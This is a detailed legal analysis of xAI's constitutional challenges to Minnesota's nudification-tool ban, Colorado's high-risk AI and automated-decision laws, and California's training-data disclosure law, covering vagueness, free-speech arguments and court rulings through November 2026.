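xAI's remaining objection is that a provider can be liable without knowing about an image or intending to allow it, even if its rules forbid nudification. The state does not deny this. It answers that xAI clearly can detect illegal use, because the company itself reported suspending 50,000 accounts and making more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. Those figures support a duty to take precautions. They are weaker support for liability without fault, since a provider with excellent filters would still be liable for a request that got past them, and could protect itself fully only by blocking many lawful pictures as well. All the state laws that survived in *VanBuren*, *Austin* and *Casillas* required at least an intentional act by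 someone with reason to know that the subject objected.

xAI did not plead vagueness, but the exemption for skilled work may raise that issue. The state offers Photoshop as an example of a permitted tool, but Photoshop now includes features that fill in part of a picture from a typed instruction. The law does not specify how much a person must do for the skill to be "substantial", and the same program can require hours of work for one edit and a few seconds for another.

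### A tool or its output

The state argues more broadly that HF 1606 does not need strict scrutiny because it regulates what a product can do, not what anyone says. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office compares Grok Imagine to lock picks and to computer code for 3D-printed guns. On this view, only xAI's users speak, and xAI cannot assert their rights because it bans and even sues users who nudify people.

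The comparison with lock-breaking software shows the argument's weakness. A program that unlocks DVDs does the same thing whatever is on the disc, so officials can identify it without watching the film. But nobody can tell whether an image generator violates HF 1606 without looking at what its pictures show and asking what a viewer would believe. The state adds that the law treats politicians and pop stars alike, but that shows only that the law does not favor one viewpoint, and it still applies to some pictures and not others because of what they depict. The *Austin* majority could call the Illinois law content-neutral because liability depended on how the defendant had obtained a private image and on the lack of consent, and neither is an element of HF 1606.

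The state has a better case against apps that do little besides nudify images. Some advertise with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want", and a sexual violence organization told legislators that 16 nudification sites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. These apps resemble the pipes and roach clips in *Hoffman Estates*, which the village regulated because sellers had "designed or marketed" them for drug use. HF 1606 has no similar limit, so it covers a general image editor that can produce a prohibited picture on the same terms as an app built for that purpose.

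The litigation over Colorado's AI law also raises the separate question of whether an AI company has speech rights in what its model produces. Even if xAI has no such rights, the overbreadth rule can let it raise the rights of others. The state objects that xAI's interests conflict with those of its users. That is true of a user who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate, but not obviously of the satirist with the sumo wrestlers, since xAI presumably wants to keep the satirist as a customer.

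If a court reaches the overbreadth question and weighs the law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, Minnesota can point to more constitutional applications than Hawaii could. Realistic examples include applying the law to sexual images of identifiable children and obscene images of adults. Legislators received an estimate that a newly launched image-editing tool, which the attorney general identifies as Grok, had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. xAI offered no comparable count of protected images, and its examples of coloring pages and restored family photographs do not help its case because the law does not cover them.

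But the state's count overstates its case, because "sexualized" is not a constitutional category and many such pictures of adults would not be obscene. The attorney general cites *Casillas* for the claim that sexual images made without consent are "constitutionally unprotected", but the court in that case upheld a law on real, private images because the law passed strict scrutiny. He also cites *Ferber* for AI-made images of children, although the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the altered image in *Anderson*. Minnesota would probably win on images of children under either approach. For images of adults, it would have to show that banning their creation is necessary, and the existing cases mostly concern sharing.

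On that point, the state argues that laws against sharing the images come too late. It says someone has to find the image first, more than half of victims do not know who made it, and the maker may live outside Minnesota. Minnesota makes a stronger case than California or Hawaii did that milder measures are inadequate. Its argument supports requiring a tool to block realistic nudity without consent, which xAI says it already tries to do, but not extending the law to swimwear or consenting adults.

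### Two refusals based mainly on delay

No judge has yet ruled on these arguments. On July 31, the day before the law took effect, Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in *Order*, denied xAI's request for an emergency order. His only reason was that xAI had waited to file until three days before the law took effect, nearly three months after the governor signed it, which suggested to him that the harm was not immediate. He had asked the parties to agree on a temporary arrangement, and when they could not, he scheduled a hearing for August 19.

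Judge Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, this time finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favored the state. On irreparable harm, he again relied heavily on timing. He wrote that xAI would have "acted more quickly" if it had truly feared such harm, as quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). On the balance of harms, he cited the damage that nudified images do and the state's undisputed interest in preventing it. That interest also matters to the constitutional question, but Frank did not decide whether the law's wording was a permissible way to serve it. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*.

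xAI sued later than the three sets of plaintiffs who challenged Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day as the nudification ban. Those plaintiffs had all sued by June 3, and the court had time to rule on July 27, the day xAI filed its complaint. xAI's delay was still much less serious than Representative Franson's in the election case, because xAI sued 81 days after the governor signed the law and before anyone could enforce it.

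Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, Miller (2026) reported on September 9 in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. But on October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI had disputed the finding that it waited too long. Press reports described the law as on hold, though xAI's original motion had sought protection only for itself.

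The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges deciding such a request normally consider how likely the appeal is to succeed and the harm to each side, so the order is a mildly bad sign for Minnesota. It does not show whether the judges doubted the law's definition, Frank's view of the delay, or both. The appeal concerns the preliminary injunction, and the Eighth Circuit could resolve it on timing alone, as it did in *Kohls v. Ellison*. Minnesota has separately asked Frank to dismiss the lawsuit.

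## Colorado's high-risk AI system

xAI sued Colorado three and a half months before it sued Minnesota. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to guard against discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. It did not ban any image or tool. Its central definition was much broader than those in the deepfake laws, but a court would probably have reviewed it more leniently unless xAI could show that the law regulated speech. The legislature replaced the law five weeks after xAI sued, before any court had ruled on the definition.

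### A definition built from other definitions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk AI system as any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". To apply this definition, a company had to work through three others.

An AI system was any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content or recommendations, that can influence its surroundings. A consequential decision was one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers many of the same areas.

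Most of the definition's breadth came from the term "substantial factor". Courts in injury cases have long used that phrase for a cause that contributed significantly to the harm, but Colorado gave it a weaker meaning. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, if it "assists in making" a consequential decision, and if it was "capable of altering the outcome". The term also included "any use" of AI to generate content, a prediction or a recommendation about a consumer that someone "used as a basis" for the decision. An AI output could therefore be a substantial factor even if it carried little weight and did not change the decision.

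The exceptions narrowed the definition of a high-risk system less than they seemed to. The law exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task". It also exempted a list of ordinary technologies, such as calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and chatbots with a policy against harmful content, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A technology that met that condition was not high-risk in the first place, so the list had little effect.

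Developers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". They had to give their customers detailed documentation and report discovered problems to the attorney general within 90 days. Companies using the systems, which the law called "deployers", had to assess each system at least once a year, tell people about it before a decision, and give anyone who received an adverse decision the reasons and a chance to appeal.

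The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a listed trait, such as race, age, disability or limited proficiency in English. It exempted a company's tests of its own system for bias. It also exempted using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

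Officials had doubts about the law from the start, as xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" in May 2024. Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. That month the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

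### xAI's complaint

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. Its complaint has six counts, and vagueness is the fifth. The others concern free speech, compelled disclosure, regulation of business outside Colorado, the burden on interstate commerce, and equal protection. Each violation could cost a company $20,000.

In the vagueness count, xAI argues that the "any use" clause is "so amorphous it encompasses virtually all uses of AI systems". Its example is a judge who has an AI system make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' law schools, graduation years and grades. The spreadsheet is content that the judge will use as a basis for hiring, although in xAI's view it could not introduce any bias.

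This objection is mainly to the definition's breadth, not its clarity. A company can be fairly sure that it falls under a definition that covers nearly everything. xAI states without qualification that Grok is a high-risk system because customers rely on it in consequential decisions. xAI had to show that the law applied to it to have standing. But under *Hoffman Estates*, a business that plainly falls within an economic regulation generally cannot challenge the regulation as vague when applied to others.

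The complaint also overstates the definition's reach. The vagueness count quotes the "any use" clause but leaves out the three-part test that comes before it. Someone who uses Grok to debug code or write a slogan is not making a decision about a person's job or loan. Within the eight areas, the definition was very broad, and the word "basis" left some uncertainty. If a loan officer reads an AI summary and then the whole file, it is unclear whether the summary was a basis for the decision.

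xAI's questions about "algorithmic discrimination" are more clearly about vagueness. The law protected people with a "perceived" trait, and xAI asks whose perception counts. It asks how "differential treatment" differs from "impact", and how either relates to the tests that courts already use. It also objects to "reasonable care" and to the duty to act on a "credible report" of discrimination, since the law does not specify whether one customer's complaint would be enough.

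xAI's best example of vagueness is "historical discrimination", which the law did not define. xAI asks how far back the term goes and whether it includes 19th-century prejudice against Irish and Italian immigrants. The law also did not define "diversity", and a company's exemption could depend on both terms.

However, the exemption covered only systems offered or used for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool, such as a tool that finds more people to invite to apply. It did not mention choosing among those people. It was therefore narrower than xAI suggests in arguing that a developer could build a model to favor certain groups and escape the duty of care. A company also knows its own purpose, as the retailer did in *Hoffman Estates*. The uncertainty about history was real, but it affected an exemption that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would rarely need.

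In late April, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued equal protection rather than vagueness, objecting that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. That argument is in tension with xAI's vagueness claim because it depends on the exemption being clear enough to permit racial preferences. Plaintiffs may make both arguments, as xAI does, but a court that accepted one would have less reason to accept the other.

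### How Colorado could defend the definitions

Colorado's strongest defense is that SB 24-205 was an economic regulation with civil penalties, so a court should apply the less strict vagueness test from *Hoffman Estates*, under which challengers rarely win.

Colorado could also argue that many of the disputed terms come from discrimination law. American courts have distinguished two forms of employment discrimination since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice, such as an unnecessary diploma requirement, that excludes one group much more than others. "Perceived" traits also have a precedent in federal disability law, which protects a worker whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled and looks to the employer's perception. "Reasonable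 care" is the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

This defense has gaps around two terms, "unlawful" and "substantial factor". If "unlawful" meant "illegal under some other statute", companies could look to existing cases, but the law would have added few new protections. The law's list of traits included some that many discrimination statutes do not mention, such as limited proficiency in English, which suggests that the legislature wanted to go further. Colorado took "substantial factor" from injury law but redefined it, so the older cases could not help anyone apply it.

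The attorney general could have filled both gaps by issuing rules. xAI argues that this power is part of the problem, because the same official would write the rules and decide whom to sue under them. For economic regulation, *Hoffman Estates* supports Colorado, since the justices expected administrative rules to clarify uncertain terms. Colorado's argument would be stronger if the rules were already in place, but the state would probably have won on vagueness if the lenient test applied.

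### Whether designing a model is speech

The lenient test would not apply to a law that threatens free speech. xAI argues that SB 24-205 threatened free speech by interfering with the company's choices as a developer and by keeping users from receiving output Grok would otherwise produce.

xAI describes the choices developers make when they build a language model. They select the training text, write sample answers for the model to imitate, reward some responses over others, and give it standing instructions called a system prompt. A developer in Oklahoma City who disliked the Denver Nuggets, for example, could train a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best basketball player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. xAI instructs Grok not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. It compares these choices to designing a video game or curating a social media feed, both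 of which the Supreme Court has treated as expression.

The comparison is convincing when a chatbot answers questions about politics or basketball, but less so when a bank's software sends Grok a loan application and gets back a risk rating, because it is hard to identify a message that xAI is trying to convey with the rating. *Moody*, the case about social media feeds, also leaves room for doubt because the majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves an AI model to determine which posts are hateful.

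xAI also claims that it could not comply without changing its training data, its model or its fine-tuning. That overstates what the law required. The duty of care covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses", and the law presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it met the documentation and reporting duties. But developers had to document what they had done to reduce discrimination, so a company that had changed nothing would have had little to report.

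xAI's second argument concerns Grok's output. It compares an exchange with Grok to a conversation with a knowledgeable person, and argues that people have a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on delivering foreign political propaganda by mail because of the rights of the Americans who would receive it, although the foreign authors had none. If that reasoning applies, a court can protect Grok's users without deciding whether a machine has rights.

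Early rulings do not settle whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The parties later settled.

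A Georgia state court took a different approach in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), after a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, including the fault requirements that the Constitution imposes to protect speakers. The ruling gave OpenAI much of the protection a publisher would have, but the judge did not need to decide whether the output was protected speech. Both cases involved chatbot conversations, not a score or recommendation that a business used to make a decision about a third person.

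Colorado can accept that Grok's output is speech and still defend SB 24-205 as a regulation of conduct. States may ban discriminatory conduct even if some of it is carried out in words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech. On this view, SB 24-205 regulated hiring and lending, and any effect on a model's words was incidental.

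xAI replies that the law applied only to output on certain subjects, such as jobs and credit, and that the attorney general would have to examine that output to find a violation. The reply is only partly right. To show algorithmic discrimination, the attorney general would look mainly at how the applicants were treated, not at whether Grok had expressed an unwelcome opinion. xAI is on firmer ground in pointing out that it does not hire or lend to anyone itself. A duty on the developer of a general-purpose model is one step further from the discriminatory act than a duty on an employer, and it is more likely to change answers that have nothing to do with hiring.

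A court could reasonably find that the duty of care regulates conduct when applied to a tool that scores job applicants, but burdens speech when applied to a general chatbot. The stricter vagueness test would then apply to the chatbot, and Colorado would have much more trouble defending the terms "historical discrimination" and "used as a basis". The disclosure duties raise a separate free speech question, which xAI has also raised against California's law on disclosing training data.

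### The pause and the replacement law

Colorado and xAI agreed to pause enforcement of SB 24-205, and Governor Polis signed its replacement on May 14, 2026. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old provisions effective January 1, 2027, six months after they were due to start. The pause appears to have covered the months when the old law would otherwise have been in force. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the old law as "never implemented".

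The new law drops the duty of care, along with the terms "high-risk", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". It therefore contains almost nothing that xAI challenged in its vagueness count, and it lacks the exemption that the Justice Department attacked. Discrimination in hiring or lending remains illegal under older statutes. The new duties mostly concern documents, notices and a rejected person's right to correct errors and ask for human review.

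The law regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) instead of AI systems. ADMT is technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", where someone uses the output to "make, guide, or assist" a decision or judgment about a person. The output can be a prediction, recommendation, classification, ranking, score or "other information". This definition is not much narrower than the old one and does not require AI, but the exclusions and the next definition narrow it.

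The law covers an ADMT only if someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, used in making the decision. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" the decision is made. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count.

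The main change from the old law is that "capable of altering the outcome" became "affects the outcome", so a company now has to consider what an AI output did to a decision rather than what it might do. This narrows the law, but the actual effect can be harder to determine, since people often do not know whether a score changed their minds. The definition is also slightly inconsistent, because a score can alter how a manager reaches a decision without changing the result.

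Other provisions make the remaining uncertainty less risky for companies. A developer has duties only for uses that it marketed, configured or contracted for. This limit resembles the "designed or marketed" wording that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hoffman Estates*. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company notice and 60 days to fix a problem before suing, unless a fix is not possible or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

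The new law has not clearly ended the lawsuit. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the starting date as January 1 "unless delayed by x.AI's pending legal challenge". Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. By November 20, Zweifel-Keegan gave the January date without that qualification. It is unclear whether the agreed pause covers the new law or whether xAI has amended its complaint to challenge that law. An amended complaint would have to rely mainly on the disclosure duties, because the new law dropped the provisions that xAI said would force it to redesign Grok.

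### Draft rules on "materially influence"

The new law allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to comment on two possible readings of de minimis. Under the first, a factor is de minimis if it has "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact". Under the second, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", as can happen when other information "played a significantly larger role".

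Suppose an AI score counts for a fifth of a hiring decision and an interview counts for the rest. The first reading would cover the score, but the second might not. The first is closer to the usual meaning of "de minimis", while the second would bring back the phrase "substantial factor", this time with roughly its ordinary meaning.

Under both versions, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it contained a ranking, score, recommendation or other inference about the person, if the decision maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and if the decision was consistent with it. Under the first version, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the manager had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score. The presumption is a useful way to clarify an uncertain term, because nobody can observe influence directly but a company can keep records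 of what a manager saw and when.

The department revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, to narrow the presumption to match the statute. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organizations asked for stronger rules instead.

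The department had also said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind the attorney general. *FCC v. Fox* supports the objection, because the Supreme Court gave little weight to an agency's promise of restraint in that case. It is unclear whether the department has since adopted final rules.

### A recruiter, a chatbot and a résumé

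Suppose a recruiter in Denver has 200 applications for one job. She pastes each résumé into a general-purpose chatbot, asks for a five-line summary, and uses the summaries to decide whom to interview.

Under SB 24-205, the recruiter's chatbot was very probably a high-risk system. Refusing someone an interview significantly affects an employment opportunity. The chatbot's summary is AI-generated content about the applicant that the recruiter uses as a basis for her decision, and it could alter the outcome, for instance by omitting a required license. The exception for chatbots would not apply, because it did not cover a chatbot that was a substantial factor in such a decision. Her employer could argue that summarizing falls under the exception for a "narrow procedural task", but that exception depended on what the system was intended to do, and a general-purpose chatbot is intended to do much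 more.

Her employer would therefore have needed a risk management program and a yearly assessment of the chatbot, and would have had to notify all 200 applicants. The chatbot's developer might have avoided the duty of care if its terms banned such uses. xAI's consumer terms prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about employment, but its business terms do not expressly do so. xAI's complaint lists summarizing résumés among Grok's uses.

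SB 26-189 changes the result. It excludes from ADMT any tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The review must be "of administrative processing", an awkward phrase that might not cover choosing whom to interview. But a second exclusion, in the definition of a consequential decision, covers summaries for human review if the system does not produce a score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. Together, the two exclusions very probably put a plain summary outside the law.

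However, the recruiter could easily take the chatbot outside the exclusion by asking it to add whether each applicant is a good fit, which is a recommendation. The case is harder if she asks only for a summary and the chatbot writes that an applicant "lacks leadership experience". The Colorado Department of Law proposed to define "other inference" to include any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", which seems to cover that remark. But the proposed rules also repeat that tools used solely for summarizing are excluded, and they do not specify whether this exclusion still applies when a summary contains an opinion.

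| What the chatbot gives the recruiter | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| A factual summary that she relies on | Very probably covered | Very probably not covered |
| A summary that includes an opinion of the applicant | Very probably covered | Unclear |
| A score or ranking that she follows | Covered | Covered |
| A score that she sees only after recording her decision | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

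The new law gives the recruiter a clearer rule for the most common case, but does so by excluding some decisions that the AI may in fact determine. If the chatbot's summary omits the license and she never opens the résumé, the applicant loses an interview because of the summary, and the employer does not have to disclose that it used AI. If she asks for a ranking instead, the employer must give advance notice, which can be a prominent link on its application page. It must also explain the ranking's role to each rejected applicant within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person who does not simply defer to the chatbot.

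## California's training-data disclosure law

xAI sued California about three months before it sued Colorado, over a law with much lighter duties. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It prohibits no output and requires no change to any model. The vagueness dispute is mostly about how much detail the summary needs. Vague deepfake laws can silence people, but a developer who is unsure about AB 2013 may publish more than it has to.

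On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit continues. He did not rule that the law is valid, and xAI's appeal was still undecided in late November.

### Who has to publish, and what

AB 2013 covers AI that can generate "derived synthetic content, such as text, images, video, and audio" with the structure and characteristics of its training data, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). That plainly includes chatbots and image generators, and nobody disputes that it includes Grok. Software that only scores job applicants, a main subject of Colorado's law, probably falls outside the definition.

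A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" such a system for public use, including individuals and government agencies. The duty applies to free and paid systems released since January 1, 2022, and again to each update that materially changes how a system works or performs. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies. It does not exempt small companies or models with downloadable weights, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

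Each developer must post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop the system. The summary must address twelve topics that call for different kinds of answers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling in which Bernal listed them.

| Kind of answer | Topics | What the text leaves open |
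|---|---|---|
| Names or descriptions | Sources or owners of the datasets; how the datasets further the system's purpose; types of data points | How specific to be |
| Numbers or dates | Number of data points; period of collection; dates of first use | What counts as one data point |
| Yes or no | Intellectual property; purchase or license; personal information; aggregate consumer information; synthetic data | Whether to answer for each dataset or for all of them together |
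| Yes or no, with the purpose | Cleaning, processing or other modification | How much of the method to reveal |

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, but had issued no guidance and brought no case by January 2026, as Sokhansanj noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

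### "100 words or 100 pages"

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary of its own the next day as a precaution. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that it had no way to know whether a high-level summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

It first complains that the law does not define "dataset" or "data point". A dataset could be each separate collection that a developer downloads, or a category as wide as all public information on the internet. A data point could be a whole document or as small as a byte, so a 500-word article could count as one data point or roughly 3,000. The law allows developers to give the number of data points in general ranges, but ranges do not help much if two developers are counting different units.

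xAI also asks how much it must explain. On the topic of how the datasets further a system's purpose, it could reveal its internal strategy for valuing each dataset, or it could write that the data make the model more effective. On intellectual property, it asks whether a simple yes or no is enough. This second question has a fairly easy answer, because the statute requires developers to state "whether" the datasets include protected material.

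A harder problem is that the list is not exhaustive. California Civil Code section 3111 introduces the whole documentation duty with the words "including, but not limited to", and the list of twelve topics within the summary is also open-ended. A developer that covers every topic therefore cannot be certain that it has met the duty.

The last complaint concerns which data the law covers. The general duty applies to data used "to train" a system, which the law defines to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. The summary, however, must describe datasets used in the system's "development", and xAI says developers use many more datasets in development than in training. One answer is that the summary is part of the documentation about training data, so it should cover only that data. That reading is sensible, but the legislature could have avoided the question by using the same term in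 both provisions.

California's defense relies on "high-level", the term that xAI attacks. According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers maintain that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. On this view, the term protects developers by limiting what the state can demand. This position would make it awkward for the attorney general to demand fine detail later, but it does not establish how little detail is enough.

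xAI's claims are also in some tension with each other. To show that California is taking its trade secrets, xAI needs the law to require valuable detail. To show vagueness, it argues that nobody can tell how much detail the law requires. It can plead both, and it does so by arguing that the state might reject the summary it has already posted. But the more clearly California commits itself to a modest reading, the weaker both claims become.

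### How the judge treated the three claims

Bernal first held that xAI had standing because the company had published a limited summary and plainly did not want to publish more, and California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He then considered trade secrets, compelled speech and vagueness separately, and found xAI's case insufficient on each for a different reason.

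The trade secrets claim failed at this stage because xAI had not described its secrets. Its complaint explained why unusual data can give a company an advantage, but did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique, that they were notably larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's objection to the complaint's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The rejection of this claim rested on a gap in xAI's evidence and did not decide what the words of AB 2013 mean.

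The main compelled-speech question was how strictly to review the law. In the federal courts of the western states, a duty to give information directly to the public generally gets strict scrutiny unless the information is commercial speech. Bernal found that it probably was, because people can use it to compare AI models when choosing one. He therefore applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case on an electric utility's advertising. That test requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. He thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data, but left open whether the state had asked for too much.

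On the vagueness claim, Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but the phrase introduces what he called a precise list. The list did not have to be complete, since the appeals court above him had held that criteria are not vague merely because they lack a set of factors. If a law with no list can be clear enough, he reasoned, one with a partial list probably is too.

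That inference is weaker than it looks. A list of factors guides a judgment, and an unlisted factor may carry less weight. AB 2013's list, however, specifies the contents of a document, and a developer that leaves out required information breaks the law. Bernal's answer would be more persuasive if a court read the twelve topics as sufficient and the open-ended words as permission to add more.

Bernal rejected the objection to "dataset" partly because xAI used the word "with ease" throughout its complaint. That use shows that the word has a meaning in the industry, but not that the industry agrees on how to count datasets. xAI's motion defines them as collections of stored information, which could describe a single spreadsheet or the contents of a phone. Bernal's better reason was that xAI had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards, though evidence from engineers could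 still change the result.

The judge did not decide how "training" differs from "development" because he wanted evidence about what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the words. He also declined to consider whether a developer must describe the data behind systems it licenses from others. xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems, and he treated its claim as an as-applied challenge, although its motion had also argued that the law was vague on its face.

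Bernal predicted that a partial list was likely enough, but on the vagueness claim as a whole he concluded only that the record was too thin to find that xAI was likely to win. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, slightly overstates this part of the ruling by summarizing it as a holding that AB 2013 was likely not vague.

### A "distinct possibility" of success

Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its speech claim under *Central Hudson*, a remark that has drawn attention as a sign of doubt about the law. He did not say the same about vagueness or trade secrets.

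Even on xAI's speech claim, a distinct possibility of success was not enough for a preliminary injunction, which requires a likelihood of success. California could therefore continue enforcing AB 2013 against xAI and everyone else the law covers.

The law firm Jones Walker notes in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that Bernal did not uphold the law, but found only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief. On the speech claim, the lack of evidence counted against xAI in March because xAI was asking for the injunction. At a final judgment under *Central Hudson*, California would have to justify the law, so the same lack of evidence could count against the state. xAI would not gain this advantage on its vagueness claim, because a challenger generally has to prove that a law is vague.

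### Whether the list makes up for "high-level"

Published summaries offer a practical test of Bernal's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted theirs without suing. Sokhansanj describes both as general, "OpenAI's particularly so". OpenAI sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Popular AI reports that OpenAI gives about 2018 as the start of collection. xAI also posted a summary that uses broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

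OpenAI and Anthropic published different amounts of detail on the same twelve topics. The list specifies which topics to cover but not how much detail to give on each. For example, "public material" identifies a source in some sense, and so would the name of a particular web archive with the dates the developer downloaded it.

OpenAI and Anthropic may both have complied with AB 2013, since a law can set a minimum and leave companies free to exceed it. The difference between their summaries therefore does not by itself prove that the law is vague. The evidence would be stronger if the attorney general accepted one summary and penalized the other but could not explain why only one complied.

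The text of AB 2013 excludes disclosures at either extreme of detail. A one-line statement that a model learned from "various data" would omit most of the topics the law lists, while the "100 pages" that xAI fears would be hard to describe as a high-level summary. The law also does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing can expect at most a source and a collection period to investigate.

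Between those extremes, the list helps most where it requires a fact that a developer can look up, such as whether it bought a dataset or when it first used the data. It helps least with sources and cleaning methods, where xAI claims to have trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a company that could disclose that it filters its datasets without revealing its new filtering technique. If California accepts answers like that, the uncertainty does developers little harm. If it does not, they have to guess how much of a valuable method to disclose, and AB 2013 has no trade-secret exemption like the one in California's separate law on frontier developers.

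The law's list of twelve topics is therefore probably specific enough to pass the lenient vagueness test for economic regulation. If a court decided that the law threatens fully protected speech, the open-ended wording would be much harder to defend. California could remove most of the problem by publishing a sample summary or announcing that a good-faith answer on all twelve topics is enough.

### The appeal

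xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the case is No. 26-1591. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the required information is "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, supported the state. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

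The judges heard argument on November 18. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question concerns the speech claim, but it also points to a weakness in the open-ended list, because the statute sets no clear limit. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it rules, and the duty to publish remains in force.

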